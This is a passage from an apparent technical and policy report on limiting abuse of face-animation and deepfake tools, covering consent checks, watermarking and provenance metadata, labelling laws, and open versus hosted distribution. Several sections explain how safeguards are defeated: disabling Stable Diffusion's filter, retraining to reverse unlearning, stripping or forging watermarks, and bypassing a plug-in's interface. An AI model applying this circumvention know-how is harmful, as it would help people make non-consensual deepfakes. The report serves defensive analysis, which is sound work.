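This check suits film animation less well because the driver and the target normally differ. An actor drives a monster, or a stand-in drives a star's digital double. The studio would have to enrol the permitted drivers for each character, and even then the check could not detect whether a permitted driver was speaking approved lines. It would also be useless in a generator that works from a written prompt, which has no driver.

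A performer's movements can identify them even without a picture. Chapariniya and colleagues cite two studies that recognised people from avatar slider settings or similar motion data. An exported animation file may therefore reveal who performed it, even though it contains no likeness of the target. A studio that publishes such files should get the performer's consent for that too.

### What enrolment costs and whom it excludes

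Consent enrolment creates a store of clear face recordings from several angles, often with voices and names, which is the material an impersonator would want. A leak does lasting damage because people can change a password but not their face. Li Yunkai points out that withdrawing consent may have little effect once a company has used the data to train a model.

How much data a tool must keep about a person depends on the product. Sora had to keep a likeness because it generated the person's appearance. A retargeting tool for studios needs less, since the studio already has the digital double. It could store only a face signature and a signed permission, and delete the enrolment video. Face signatures still need protection, because anyone who has one can use it to recognise the person elsewhere.

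Services that also check identity documents take away users' anonymity. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher whom Ostrovsky quotes, sees this as a trade-off because verified names make illegal use easier to trace, but people value being anonymous. A tool can reduce the conflict by requiring only the person whose face is animated to prove that the face is theirs. The animator may only need an account that the provider can suspend.

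Some honest people will fail the checks. Prashnani and colleagues found that their system was worse at distinguishing people with less expressive faces. Facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease could cause similar difficulties, and some people may be unable to pass a liveness check that requires a smile or a head turn. People without an accepted document may not even reach the liveness check. The service needs another way to verify all these people, such as a video call with a trained employee, but impostors will try to use it too.

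An age difference can cause a face check to fail even when everyone has consented. Li reports that the actors Joey Wong and Lawrence Ng have licensed their youthful likenesses for AI productions. A program that compares the actor at the camera with a digital double several decades younger may classify them as different people. The studio would then need the actor to enrol and explicitly approve the younger double, and a person to check that it depicts the actor.

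A tool that admits only enrolled faces has no workable way to allow satire. Sora tried to block public figures except those who had made a character of themselves, so a politician could prevent realistic parody by not enrolling. Those who did enrol could exclude political content through their instructions. A toolmaker could add an exception for satire, but an employee would have to judge each request, and a fraudster could describe a fake endorsement as a joke.

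The dead cannot pass a liveness check either. After criticism of Sora videos showing dead and living celebrities, OpenAI stopped allowing celebrity likenesses without express consent. For a person who has died, someone else has to give that consent, and the service has to examine documents instead of a face. People can also consent before they die, as the Chinese actor You Benchang did when he authorised the use of his likeness and voice in an AI short drama. A documentary maker may find nobody with the authority to consent for a historical figure, and a tool that admits only enrolled faces would have to refuse.

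## Marking what the tool produces

A consent check cannot cover everything a user might do with a finished file, so many toolmakers also mark their output. A provenance mark is a label, signed record or hidden signal that shows where a file came from. Marking does not rule out any misuse, since the tool can still make the same videos. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a press release from Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud.

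A mark can show that a clip is synthetic after it has been made, if someone checks for it. It is probably most useful against faked political speech, because a journalist or a platform can check a suspicious clip before it spreads further. It is less useful against fraud, since a person on a video call with their supposed boss has little reason to run a detector. With sexual imagery, the victim suffers even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. A mark that leads back to an account can help investigators in all three cases, and it may deter users who expect to be traced.

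### Labels, signatures, watermarks and logs

A visible label is the simplest mark and needs no software to read, but it is easy to crop out. OpenAI says many Sora videos had a label that moved around the frame and included the creator's name. Cropping one strip of the frame won't remove a moving label, but the label spoils the picture for honest film-makers.

Signed metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. In outline, it works like this:

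1. The tool writes a record of which program made the file, when, and from what material.
2. It calculates a hash of the content, which is a short number that changes if the content changes at all, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the toolmaker has.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses the toolmaker's public key to check the signature.

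The check fails if someone alters the video or the record, but if someone deletes the record, there is nothing left to check. The signature identifies who signed the record but does not show that the scene in the video happened.

A hidden watermark is part of the picture itself. One program changes the brightness of many pixels very slightly, in a pattern that encodes a string of bits, and another program reads the bits back. Developers often train the two together on compressed, cropped or blurred pictures so that the pattern survives such changes. The toolmaker can add the watermark to each finished picture, or adjust the generator's weights until every picture it produces contains the pattern. The second method leaves no separate marking step for a user to skip, although someone who has the weights can retrain them to remove the watermark.

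The provider of a hosted tool can log the account, the time and a fingerprint of the output for each job. A fingerprint is a short description of the content that changes little when someone compresses the file. An investigator can later compare a suspicious clip with the stored fingerprints. Because the log stays with the provider, the user has nothing to strip from the file and would have to alter the clip enough to prevent a match. OpenAI said its internal search tools for images and sound could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy", but gave no figure.

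A log can also record who has a copy of the software. Girbig and colleagues suggest leaving the deepfake model out of the retargeting tool and offering it as a plug-in that users can download only after authenticating. They presume that this would make forensic analysis of misuse more successful. A list of downloaders narrows the search for a culprit, but if 5,000 people have the same plug-in, any of them could have made the video. To link a video to one downloader, the provider would have to give each copy its own watermark.

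### Adapting a system made for news

The Munich team also proposes watermarking the synthesised video and recording the history of the input material in a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly alter. They took the idea from Alattar, Sharma and Scriven, whose 2020 system protects genuine news footage. The system, which originated at the watermarking company Digimarc, embeds watermarks in the sound and picture of news videos (Digimarc, 2020). A trusted news agency adds them when it records a clip or before distributing it. Each watermark contains an identifier that links to an entry in the blockchain.

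Social networks then check videos for the watermarks. Their detectors can warn a viewer that a news video is inauthentic, stop it from spreading through the network, and help investigators find other copies. They can also show which part of a clip someone has altered. The 2020 paper supported the design with proof-of-concept simulations rather than a trial on a working network. A 2025 patent, *System for mitigating the problem of deepfake media content using watermarking*, extends the design from news agencies to trusted content producers in general.

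Girbig and colleagues' version reverses what the mark means, which makes it weaker. A news agency wants its watermark to survive because viewers trust footage that has it, and a forger would have to add a convincing one to a fake. If the watermark identifies synthetic video instead, the forger gains by removing it, and a missing watermark proves little because many other tools do not add one.

The blockchain adds less here than it does for news. News agencies and networks that do not fully trust one another may want a record that none of them controls, but a single toolmaker that writes and reads all the entries could use an ordinary database. Neither kind of record can show that the first entry was true. A permanent shared history of a studio's source material could also reveal an unreleased film, though recording only hashes would reduce that risk.

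In the Munich pipeline, the watermark would also be on a video that animators do not normally publish, and the pattern would not carry over into the control settings. The watermark would mainly be useful if someone took frames from the temporary folder and used them in a fake video, because it could show that the frames came from the tool.

### How certain a detector can be

A watermark detector has to tolerate some errors, because compression and editing change some of the hidden bits. Suppose a tool embeds the same 48 bits in every picture, and the detector reports a mark if at least 41 of them match. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time. The probability of 41 or more matches is then the number of ways to get such a result divided by the number of possible 48-bit strings:

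[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

Here C(48, 41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 bits match. The result is about three false alarms in 10 million unmarked files. A lower threshold detects more damaged marks but causes more false alarms. The table assumes that editing flips each bit independently, with a probability of 10% or 20%.

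| Matching bits required | False alarms per 10 million unmarked files | Marked files missed if 10% of bits flip | Marked files missed if 20% of bits flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 3 | 10% | 77% |
| 38 | 308 | 0.7% | 36% |
| 36 | 3,586 | 0.07% | 15% |
| 34 | 27,576 | 0.004% | 4% |

The best threshold depends on how many unmarked files the detector checks. A platform might receive 100 million unmarked videos and 10,000 marked ones in which a fifth of the bits have flipped. With a threshold of 41, it would find about 2,300 of the marked videos and wrongly flag 31 unmarked ones. With a threshold of 36, it would find about 8,500 but wrongly flag almost 36,000, so roughly four in five flags would be mistaken. A platform that automatically labels or removes videos needs the stricter threshold, while an investigator with one suspicious clip can use the looser one and look for other evidence.

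Tracing individual users is harder. If each of a million users has a different 48-bit code, the detector must compare each file with all of them. If the threshold is 41 matching bits, an unmarked file has about a 27% chance of matching somebody's code, so an innocent user could easily come under suspicion. Requiring 45 matching bits reduces that chance to about one in 15,000, but the detector then misses 72% of marked files in which a tenth of the bits have flipped.

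A longer code helps, and so does combining the frames of a video. If each frame contains the same code and a fifth of the bits in each frame flip independently, a majority vote over nine frames reduces the error rate to about 2% per bit. The real improvement is usually smaller because compression tends to damage neighbouring frames in similar ways. The false-alarm figures are also idealised, since they assume that a detector reads random bits from unmarked pictures. A toolmaker should test that assumption on a large collection of real unmarked pictures.

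### Which marks survive

European Union law requires methods of marking AI content to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), when the EU's code of practice for marking came out in 2026, no single technique met all four requirements for content that might circulate online, so the code asks for at least two layers of marking for most content. The news industry's standards body, IPTC (2026), says more broadly that no technical solution currently meets all four.

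Signed metadata is easy to lose even when nobody wants to remove it. A screen recording copies the picture without the metadata, and a platform that converts an uploaded video to its own format may discard it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. The test used one video, so it is weak evidence of how often each platform fails, but it shows that a mark can be present at upload and still not reach the viewer.

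Metadata is even less useful on a live call. A face-swapping program sends its output to a virtual camera as a stream of pictures, so there is no file to carry a signed record. Only a label or watermark in the picture could reach the bank or employee on the other end. The call software would have to detect it within seconds, after heavily compressing the video.

C2PA handles lost metadata by keeping a second copy of the record elsewhere. According to TechInformed, the standard can combine the hash with a "soft binding", such as a hidden watermark or a fingerprint. If a platform strips the metadata from a video, software can read an identifier in the watermark, find the stored record and display it again. The watermark only has to preserve a short identifier, while the record can hold as much detail as the toolmaker wants. If the video has lost both its metadata and its watermark, software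 can no longer connect it to the record.

A watermark can survive accidental damage more easily than a deliberate attack. Compression and resizing follow standard methods, so a developer can train a watermark to withstand them. An attacker can try many alterations and keep the one that removes the mark with the least visible damage. Access to the detector makes this easier, because it shows the attacker when an attempt has worked. The European code nevertheless calls for free public detectors, because a mark that only its maker can read is of little use to journalists. California also requires a public detector but lets providers limit access to prevent malicious use.

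An attacker may also want to add a mark to real footage. A politician's supporters could try to copy a watermark from a synthetic video onto an authentic, embarrassing recording, then cite the detector's result as proof that the recording is fake. Signed metadata resists this better, because forging it requires the toolmaker's secret key. A provider that keeps logs could also check whether its tool generated the recording.

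### Marks for animation without pixels

Image watermarks do not suit a tool that returns only slider settings. The studio applies those settings to its own character, then lights and renders every frame and composites it with backgrounds and effects. The studio creates every pixel in the finished film after the tool returns the settings, so a mark has to be attached to the motion, the character or the final video.

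The tool can sign an exported settings file in the same way as a video. This helps a studio track which shots used the tool, but animators export settings in order to change them, and the signature stops matching the data as soon as they change a single value. Importing the curves into a scene may also drop the signed record. To keep the history intact, the animation software would have to sign a new record after each change.

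The tool could hide a pattern in the motion values by raising some and lowering others by 0.002. In the earlier example rig, a full smile moves the mouth corner 10 mm, so this change moves it 0.02 mm. If the character's face is 150 mm wide and fills 600 pixels, the corner shifts by less than a tenth of a pixel. An investigator with the original settings file could read the pattern, but one with only the compressed video would struggle to measure such small movements.

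A change of 0.05 would move the corner by two pixels, which is easier to measure but may look like a tremor. An animator would smooth it out without knowing it was a watermark. Changing the timing, exaggerating an expression or converting the settings to another rig would also disturb the pattern. A slower pattern might survive some of this, but it would change the actor's performance.

A hosted tool can log a fingerprint of each performance, based on the timing of blinks, lip movements and eyebrow raises. These remain visible after rendering because retargeting is meant to preserve them. An investigator could track the face in a suspicious video and search the log for the same sequence. This should be easier than avatar fingerprinting, which has to recognise a person's habits across different performances. A user could still defeat the search by editing the timing or joining several takes.

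A match would show that the motion probably came from the tool, and the provider could use the log to identify the account. But the user who exported the motion may not have made the fake, since studios pass animation files between departments and contractors. The provider would also store information about unreleased performances, which many studios would refuse to allow.

**The character.** The likeness comes from the 3D head, so a mark there is more closely tied to the harm. The maker of a digital double could hide a watermark in the skin texture, the flat picture the software wraps around the head. Some of the watermark may survive in the rendered video, although lighting, camera angle and make-up effects would distort it. The head file could also include a signed consent record for the rendering program to check. Neither measure affects an abuser who builds an unmarked head from a photograph.

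An honest studio can sign its finished video and disclose that it used a synthetic face, but someone making a fake political speech will leave out the disclosure. The maker of the rendering program could watermark all of its output, but a dragon, a kitchen advertisement and a fake politician would all carry the same mark, so viewers could learn little from it about whether a video was deceptive.

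For a tool that exports only controls, the fingerprint log is therefore the option most likely to work after a full render. To keep the log, the provider has to run the tool on its own servers or at least receive data from each job. A studio that cannot send its footage to an outside company would have to keep the log itself, which helps with internal investigations but not if the studio is responsible for the abuse.

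### What the labelling laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers, who make generative AI systems, to mark their output in a form that software can detect, and requires deployers, who use the systems, to disclose deepfakes. The European Commission defines a deepfake as an artificial image, sound or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A synthesised video of a cartoon squirrel therefore needs the provider's machine-readable mark but no deepfake label.

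These duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, so it now covers both old and new systems. The law firm Cobalt says that providers need not mark content already in circulation before 2 August, although the Commission recommends it where feasible. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

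The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes the code as voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs it. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that use other methods must show that those are adequate.

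A provider that follows the code adds signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Fingerprints and logs are optional extras, and the law firm PLMJ notes that they are not sufficient on their own. PLMJ also lists cases where one kind of mark is enough, including some systems built into physical products. The code has further consequences for a face-animation tool, which IPTC sets out:

- If a user uploads a picture that already has metadata marks, the tool should keep them in the output where this is technically feasible.
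- The terms of use must forbid users from intentionally stripping metadata from generated content.
- The provider must offer a free way to check whether its system made a file.
- By 2 February 2027, providers must make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker does not have to try each company's detector in turn.

Artistic, satirical and fictional works have special disclosure rules, which should help studios that animate digital doubles. IPTC quotes the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who makes a fake video of a classmate at home therefore has no duty under this law to label it, although the toolmaker still has to mark the file.

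California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. At first it covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly users, but an amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September. The law now applies to anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, so a small company that sells a deepfake plug-in there is no longer exempt.

The amended text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, requires a hidden disclosure in images, video and sound where technically feasible. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also include a unique identifier and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Content that the system has only cropped, resized or slightly recoloured does not need the disclosure. Providers must offer a free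 verification tool, and each violation can cost $5,000 a day.

The legislature dropped the earlier duty to offer users a visible label, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains. It also removed an exemption for services that provide only professionally made film and television, but kept one for video games. Providers do not have to monitor licensees, but a provider that learns a licensee has modified its system to break the rules has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice of non-compliance. Large platforms must make provenance information available to users from 1 January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from 2028.

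China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and rely more on visible labels. Services that generate or swap faces must put a visible notice on the video and record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic and which provider made it. If a user asks for a file without the visible notice, the provider may supply one as long as the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the provider keeps a log of the request for at least six months. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and add their own notice when they find it.

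A tool that exports only slider settings appears to fall outside the European and Californian marking duties. The European rule covers synthetic sound, images, video and text, and a list of jaw and eyebrow positions is not obviously any of these. California's definition of a generative system might include a program that creates animation curves, but the duty to mark applies only to images, video and sound. If the toolmaker lets users export the synthesised video, both laws are likely to apply to that video. Keeping the video inside the tool avoids a legal burden and a risk of abuse, but it also means that a fake made later with the exported motion may carry no mark from the tool.

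## When the user holds the code or the model

Filters, consent checks and hidden watermarks work only while the tool runs as its maker built it. How easily a user can change the tool depends largely on how the maker distributes it.

### Four ways to distribute a tool

| Arrangement | What the user holds | What a skilled user can change | Limits that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted tool | An account | Inputs and settings | All of them, while the provider maintains them |
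| Closed desktop program | A compiled program, including the model | The program's checks, with effort | Most against casual users, few against programmers |
| Open-source program | Readable code | Any check, label or log | Missing abilities that are hard to add |
| Released weights | The model itself | The code around the model and much of what the model can do | An output format that contains no pictures |

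A hosted tool gives the provider the most control, because every check runs on a computer the user cannot reach. If someone finds a way past a filter, the provider can fix it for everyone at once. Offering retraining as a service weakens this protection, because customers can change what the model does without holding the weights. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, note that OpenAI has let customers retrain GPT-4o, one of its closed models. A face-animation provider that offered retraining would have to check customers' training pictures and test the retrained model.

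A provider that hosts its model can enforce limits on its use, but it still has to set them. In late December 2025, users asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Although xAI hosted Grok, the chatbot produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, as Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in an updated version of *Video Deepfake Abuse*.

The limit also has to cover every way of reaching the model. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describe how the social network X restricted its chatbot, Grok, to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026. Journalists found that non-paying users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and phone app.

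A closed desktop program is harder to alter than open code, but it must include the weights to run. Even if the maker encrypts them, the program must decrypt them on the user's computer. A skilled user can extract the model or remove a check, then share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Secrecy also prevents honest users from seeing what the program does. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees recalled a closed face-swapping program whose maker had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it, so that users' computers earned money for him.

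### A deepfake project that decided against limits

In 2022, Widder and colleagues published interviews with eleven members of an open-source face-swapping project on how they thought about misuse. The group, all men, included programmers, testers, moderators, and hobby and professional users. The researchers chose this project because it had publicly taken a position on ethics. The interviews therefore show what developers do when they already want to discourage abuse, and other projects may well do less.

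The leaders had discussed two technical measures but decided against both. One was an image-recognition filter to stop people from making pornography with the program. The other was a visible or hidden watermark to identify the result as a deepfake.

Anyone can read and edit the code, so many members saw no point in a restriction that another programmer could simply delete. Some also objected on principle, because they felt that forced restrictions would invade users' computers.

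The leaders also worried about a fork, which is a copy of the project that other people develop separately. One leader thought a filter would backfire because users who ran into it would move to a fork without the filter or the original project's ethical guidelines and moderators. Another member recalled that copies of a program popular with music pirates spread widely after GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed it.

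These objections partly reflect Freedom 0, the free software movement's principle that users have the right to run a program for any purpose. The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which guarantees that right and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass that right on. Members felt constrained by the licence, although one leader who complained about it had helped to choose it. Changing it later would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous. The GPL does allow developers to put a filter in their own version, but it also allows other people to remove it.

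The leaders chose to withhold technical support instead. Users help one another with the software on the project's chat server and message board, where more than 500 people are often online at once. The leaders threaten to immediately ban anyone who even discusses sexual content there. This includes consensual pornography, because the leaders have no practical way to check consent.

This policy works only if people reveal what they are making, and one leader acknowledged that abusers do not. Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, but he overlooked those uses because the reports helped him improve the program.

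The leaders' reasoning is not entirely consistent. Refusing support hinders people who cannot get the program working by themselves, and a filter would hinder many of the same people, since they could not remove it. The argument about forks is also weaker for pornography than for other uses, because people who make it already hide it from the moderators, so the project has little influence over them to lose. The argument is stronger if the filter makes many mistakes, because honest users would also want to leave.

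The member who thought restrictions would stop many people was thinking of those who want to make abusive pornography. In his view, they want the result and care little about how the program works. The laborious setup already deters some of them, and he expected built-in restrictions to stop many more, except for very good programmers. This is plausible, but one such programmer can publish an unrestricted copy for everyone else. The interviews can't show whether he was right, because the project never tried a filter. Widder and colleagues recommend that researchers study how long such restrictions last and what effect they have.

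Another member noted that some hosted deepfake apps filter nude pictures. They can do this because users upload photos to a central server, whereas this project's users run the program themselves.

Widder and colleagues distinguish harms of implementation from harms of use. An implementation harm results from a fault in the code, data or algorithm, which developers can correct without changing the program's purpose. For example, if a face filter wrongly rejected dark-skinned characters more often than others, better training data might help. A harm of use can occur even when the program works as intended, so fixing bugs does not prevent it. The researchers describe these as two ends of a continuum, because a program's design makes some uses easier than others.

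Open code makes it easier to find harms caused by how a program is built. Outsiders can inspect the code for a hidden cryptocurrency miner or check how a filter makes decisions. But they cannot see what people do with their own copies, and an abuser can download the program instead of writing one.

### What a model can do beyond its menus

Removing a menu item often leaves the underlying ability in place when the tool uses a learned model. If an ordinary program has no function for exporting video, a user who wants one has to write it. But a neural network usually has no separate code for animating photographs. The weights that animate a rendered face can often animate a photographed one too, and the interface only controls which pictures reach them.

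Stability AI released the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, along with a filter for sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues report that users could switch the filter off with a trivial change to the code that ran the model. People also extended the model in ways the company had not offered. A month after the release, researchers presented DreamBooth, a technique that uses a few pictures of a particular person to teach an image generator what that person looks like.

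A developer can try to keep a model from learning an ability by removing the relevant pictures from its training data. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2, after training version 1 on largely unfiltered pictures from the internet. Kamachee and colleagues counted modified versions of each model on Civitai, a site where people share them. The last column is an estimate based on their ratios of sexual to other modified versions.

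| Model | Sexual images in the training data | Sexual variants | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Mostly unfiltered | 37,075 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered | 186 | about 930 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | about 27,600 |

Version 2 had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than version 1, but also about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds, so most of the drop reflects the model's general unpopularity. Complaints on Reddit suggest that the filtering contributed to its unpopularity, and that users also found the model poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The ratio of sexual to other variants fell from 0.49 to 0.20, which is better evidence of the filtering's effect, though Kamachee and colleagues note that other differences between the models may have contributed.

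Creţu and colleagues tested filtering more directly by training models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They examined a proposal to remove pictures of children from training data so that a model could not produce sexual images of them, and used a harmless stand-in for the prohibited images. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the pictures of children, so millions would remain in a collection of billions. The team concluded that current filtering offers limited protection when the model's weights are closed and none when they are open. Further training can restore the missing ability even after perfect filtering.

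Filtering also damaged related abilities. For example, the filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds and young women. A face-animation model trained without real faces might similarly be worse at animating realistic invented characters.

Creţu and colleagues also give a way to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough. An attacker may spend time adapting the model and then has to make attempts until one succeeds, so the safeguard is adequate if

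time to adapt + time per attempt × attempts needed ≥ required delay

The developer chooses the delay, for instance 20 years. If a hosted tool does not offer retraining, the time to adapt is zero and the number of attempts has to be very large. For released weights, the team recommends that adapting the model take about as much effort as training one from scratch.

Having to train a replacement would be a high barrier for a large image generator but a low one for a small retargeting model. Choi and colleagues' system, for example, took only about 13 hours to train. Even if nobody could undo the safeguards in such a model, an abuser with the training code and suitable pictures could train a new one in less than a day.

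### Which safeguards survive retraining

Developers can also suppress an ability in a finished model by adjusting its weights, a process called unlearning. If a retargeting model were trained to return a black image for real faces, that safeguard would also depend on the model's weights. Someone could sabotage such safeguards deliberately, but studios could also weaken them unintentionally by training the tools on their own characters.

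Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, took versions of Stable Diffusion protected by eleven different methods and retrained them on harmless material. Their robustness score is

R = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

where Δ is the change in the model's harmfulness score. If nothing changes, R is 0.5, and it falls below that when harmful output increases. After retraining all the weights on everyday pictures, four of the eleven methods scored below 0.5. With captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, six had an average below 0.5. Training only a small add-on to the model was safer, and just two methods fell below the line. Two others stayed above it in every test of this model.

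The score makes small changes look large. Under the published formula, a three-point increase on a 100-point harmfulness scale gives an R of 0.05, so the score is better at showing which safeguards weakened than by how much. Image quality improved after retraining for all eleven, so a studio that judged its new model by the pictures would have no reason to suspect a problem. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) had already found that suppressed content can return after harmless retraining, and warned that many users do not know this.

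Some methods also resist deliberate attempts to restore what the developers removed. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that models unlearned in the ordinary way quickly relearn to make harmful images, while models unlearned with its own method made fewer after the same amount of retraining. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2025 method that withstood up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual images and still let the model learn from harmless ones. These methods make misuse harder, but the results do not show that they would stop a patient user.

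Language models have the same weakness. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes resistance to tampering as an unsolved problem, because existing methods are inefficient or unstable, or make the model worse at ordinary tasks. Developers of video models have published little about tampering resistance. Kamachee and colleagues looked at ten popular open-weight video generators and found no developer who reported testing for sexual content after harmful retraining.

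Most of this research concerns nudity and violence. Protecting a retargeting model would probably be harder, because animating a realistic rendering is so similar to animating a photograph that a model that does the first might need only a little retraining to do the second.

A limit is much more likely to last if it is part of the network's output format. Audio2Face, for example, returns only motion, even after retraining, so a user who wanted video would have to attach a separate image generator.

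This choice matters most before release, because a developer cannot recall weights that other people have copied. When Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another site, Hugging Face. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Kamachee and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, for example by first offering a hosted test version, so that the developer can find and fix problems before publishing the weights.

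### A replaceable deepfake plug-in

Girbig and colleagues propose a plug-in that users download after authenticating. The provider would keep full control over what it distributes, so it could refuse banned users or withdraw a version that was easy to abuse.

Identity checks control access only until the download is complete. The user can then copy the weights, retrain them or give them to someone whose identity was never checked. A verified name also does not show what a person intends to do with the model.

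A modular design makes the plug-in easier to misuse outside the tool, because interchangeable plug-ins all have to accept and return the same kinds of data. In the Munich pipeline, they would take an actor's video and a picture of the character, and return a synthesised video. A programmer could write a simple program that calls the plug-in directly, supplies a photograph instead of the character, and saves the result, which would bypass the indirect use that was supposed to protect the model.

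The provider also loses control if users can swap in newer models, as the team recommends. An abuser who already has an unrestricted model gains little, because they can run it without the tool. The bigger problem is that honest users would want better picture quality, and each upgrade could replace a protected model with an unprotected one. The tool might also provide a convenient interface for a research model that was difficult to run.

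The provider could review new models, digitally sign the ones it approves, and have the tool load only those. This would stop casual users of a closed program from loading other models, but in an open-source version anyone could delete the signature check. The provider could also run and update the models on its own servers. Users would get newer models without holding the weights, but studios would have to send their footage to the provider.

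A better solution might be for the tool to accept only slider settings or point movements from plug-ins. Users could still replace one model with another, but the official plug-in would not have to produce video, so the provider could allow upgrades without distributing a face-swapping model. Existing deepfake models would need a second network to convert their pictures into settings.

### Where else prevention could act

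Interface limits only work if the toolmaker wants to prevent abuse. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, describe an industry that exists to enable abuse. They report nearly 200 programs that let people without technical skills turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude within minutes, and over 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order. They say the programs build on open-source models such as DeepFaceLab, DeepNude and FaceSwap. FaceSwap has a zero-tolerance policy on sexual content but, they point out, no real technical barrier to making it.

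It is less clear which models the programs use today. In their 2026 follow-up, Ding and colleagues note that the apps do not name their models, and say they know of no study of which models the apps use. Such a study would be valuable because, if most of the apps rely on a few released models, the developers of those models could do much to reduce the abuse.

Several of the countermeasures in a 2024 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology do not fit this industry, according to Ding and Suresh. Blocking words in written requests does not help when the user only uploads a photograph, and the same is true of a face-animation tool. Databases of known illegal images are more useful against child abuse material than against fake nudes of adults, which may be consensual. Labels do not help either, since many of the programs already mark their pictures as fake.

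Other companies can still act, since the programs need hosting, customers and a way to collect money. Ding and colleagues identify eleven kinds of technology that support this abuse, from training data and models to search engines, advertising platforms and payment processors. They cite an audit of 85 "nudifier" websites, 62 of which used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver content and 53 of which let users sign in with a Google account. Another investigation found 55 such apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage. In May 2025, MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed after a service provider cut it off.

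Such companies can also influence developers who do not want their software associated with abuse. Before Widder and colleagues interviewed the members of the face-swapping project, Google had removed it from search results and GitHub had put its page behind a login. A leader worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct as a condition of lifting the login requirement. The leaders felt this was unfair because a rival project that linked to a pornographic site had apparently not faced the same restrictions. GitHub could also have asked for a filter in the official version. Users could still have avoided the filter, but they would have had to edit the code themselves or find another copy.

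## Older tools that refuse a forbidden object: banknotes, gun parts and DNA

Like the makers of face-animation tools, makers of older technologies have tried to build in refusals. Popular image editors have refused to open pictures of banknotes since the early 2000s. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous organism, and a New York law of 2026 will require 3D printers to reject designs for guns. Each of these checks works like a blocklist of protected faces, because someone keeps a list of forbidden objects and software compares every job with it. How well these checks work depends on the kind of object and who keeps the list, as well as on the software.

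### Banknotes in image editors

Photoshop contains a counterfeit deterrence system that stops customers from opening detailed pictures of banknotes, according to Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*. Adobe added it at the request of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which had commissioned the technology. CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the group has 32 members, all central banks or note-printing authorities, and that hardware and software makers adopt the system voluntarily.

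The method is secret, but Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, tested it by automatically generating altered pictures of banknotes and recording which ones Photoshop and a rival editor, Paint Shop Pro, refused. The two programs made the same decisions in borderline cases, so they probably contained the same code. That code came from Digimarc, the company behind the watermarks for news footage. Adobe and the maker of Paint Shop Pro said they had no access to the source code or the details of the algorithm. The central banks therefore decide what the check looks for, and the editor's maker decides only whether to include it.

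Colour photocopiers use a simpler method, looking for the "Eurion constellation", a pattern of small rings that central banks print on their notes. On the US $20 note, the rings are the zeros of the small yellow 20s scattered across the background. Murdoch found that the editors ignored this pattern. They refused a £10 note even after he had blanked out every constellation.

Both editors responded quickly to an ordinary photograph or an unaltered note, but took a few extra seconds on borderline pictures. Murdoch inferred that the code adds up a score from a series of tests, then refuses pictures that score above an upper limit, opens those that score below a lower limit, and runs a slower, presumably more accurate test on the rest.

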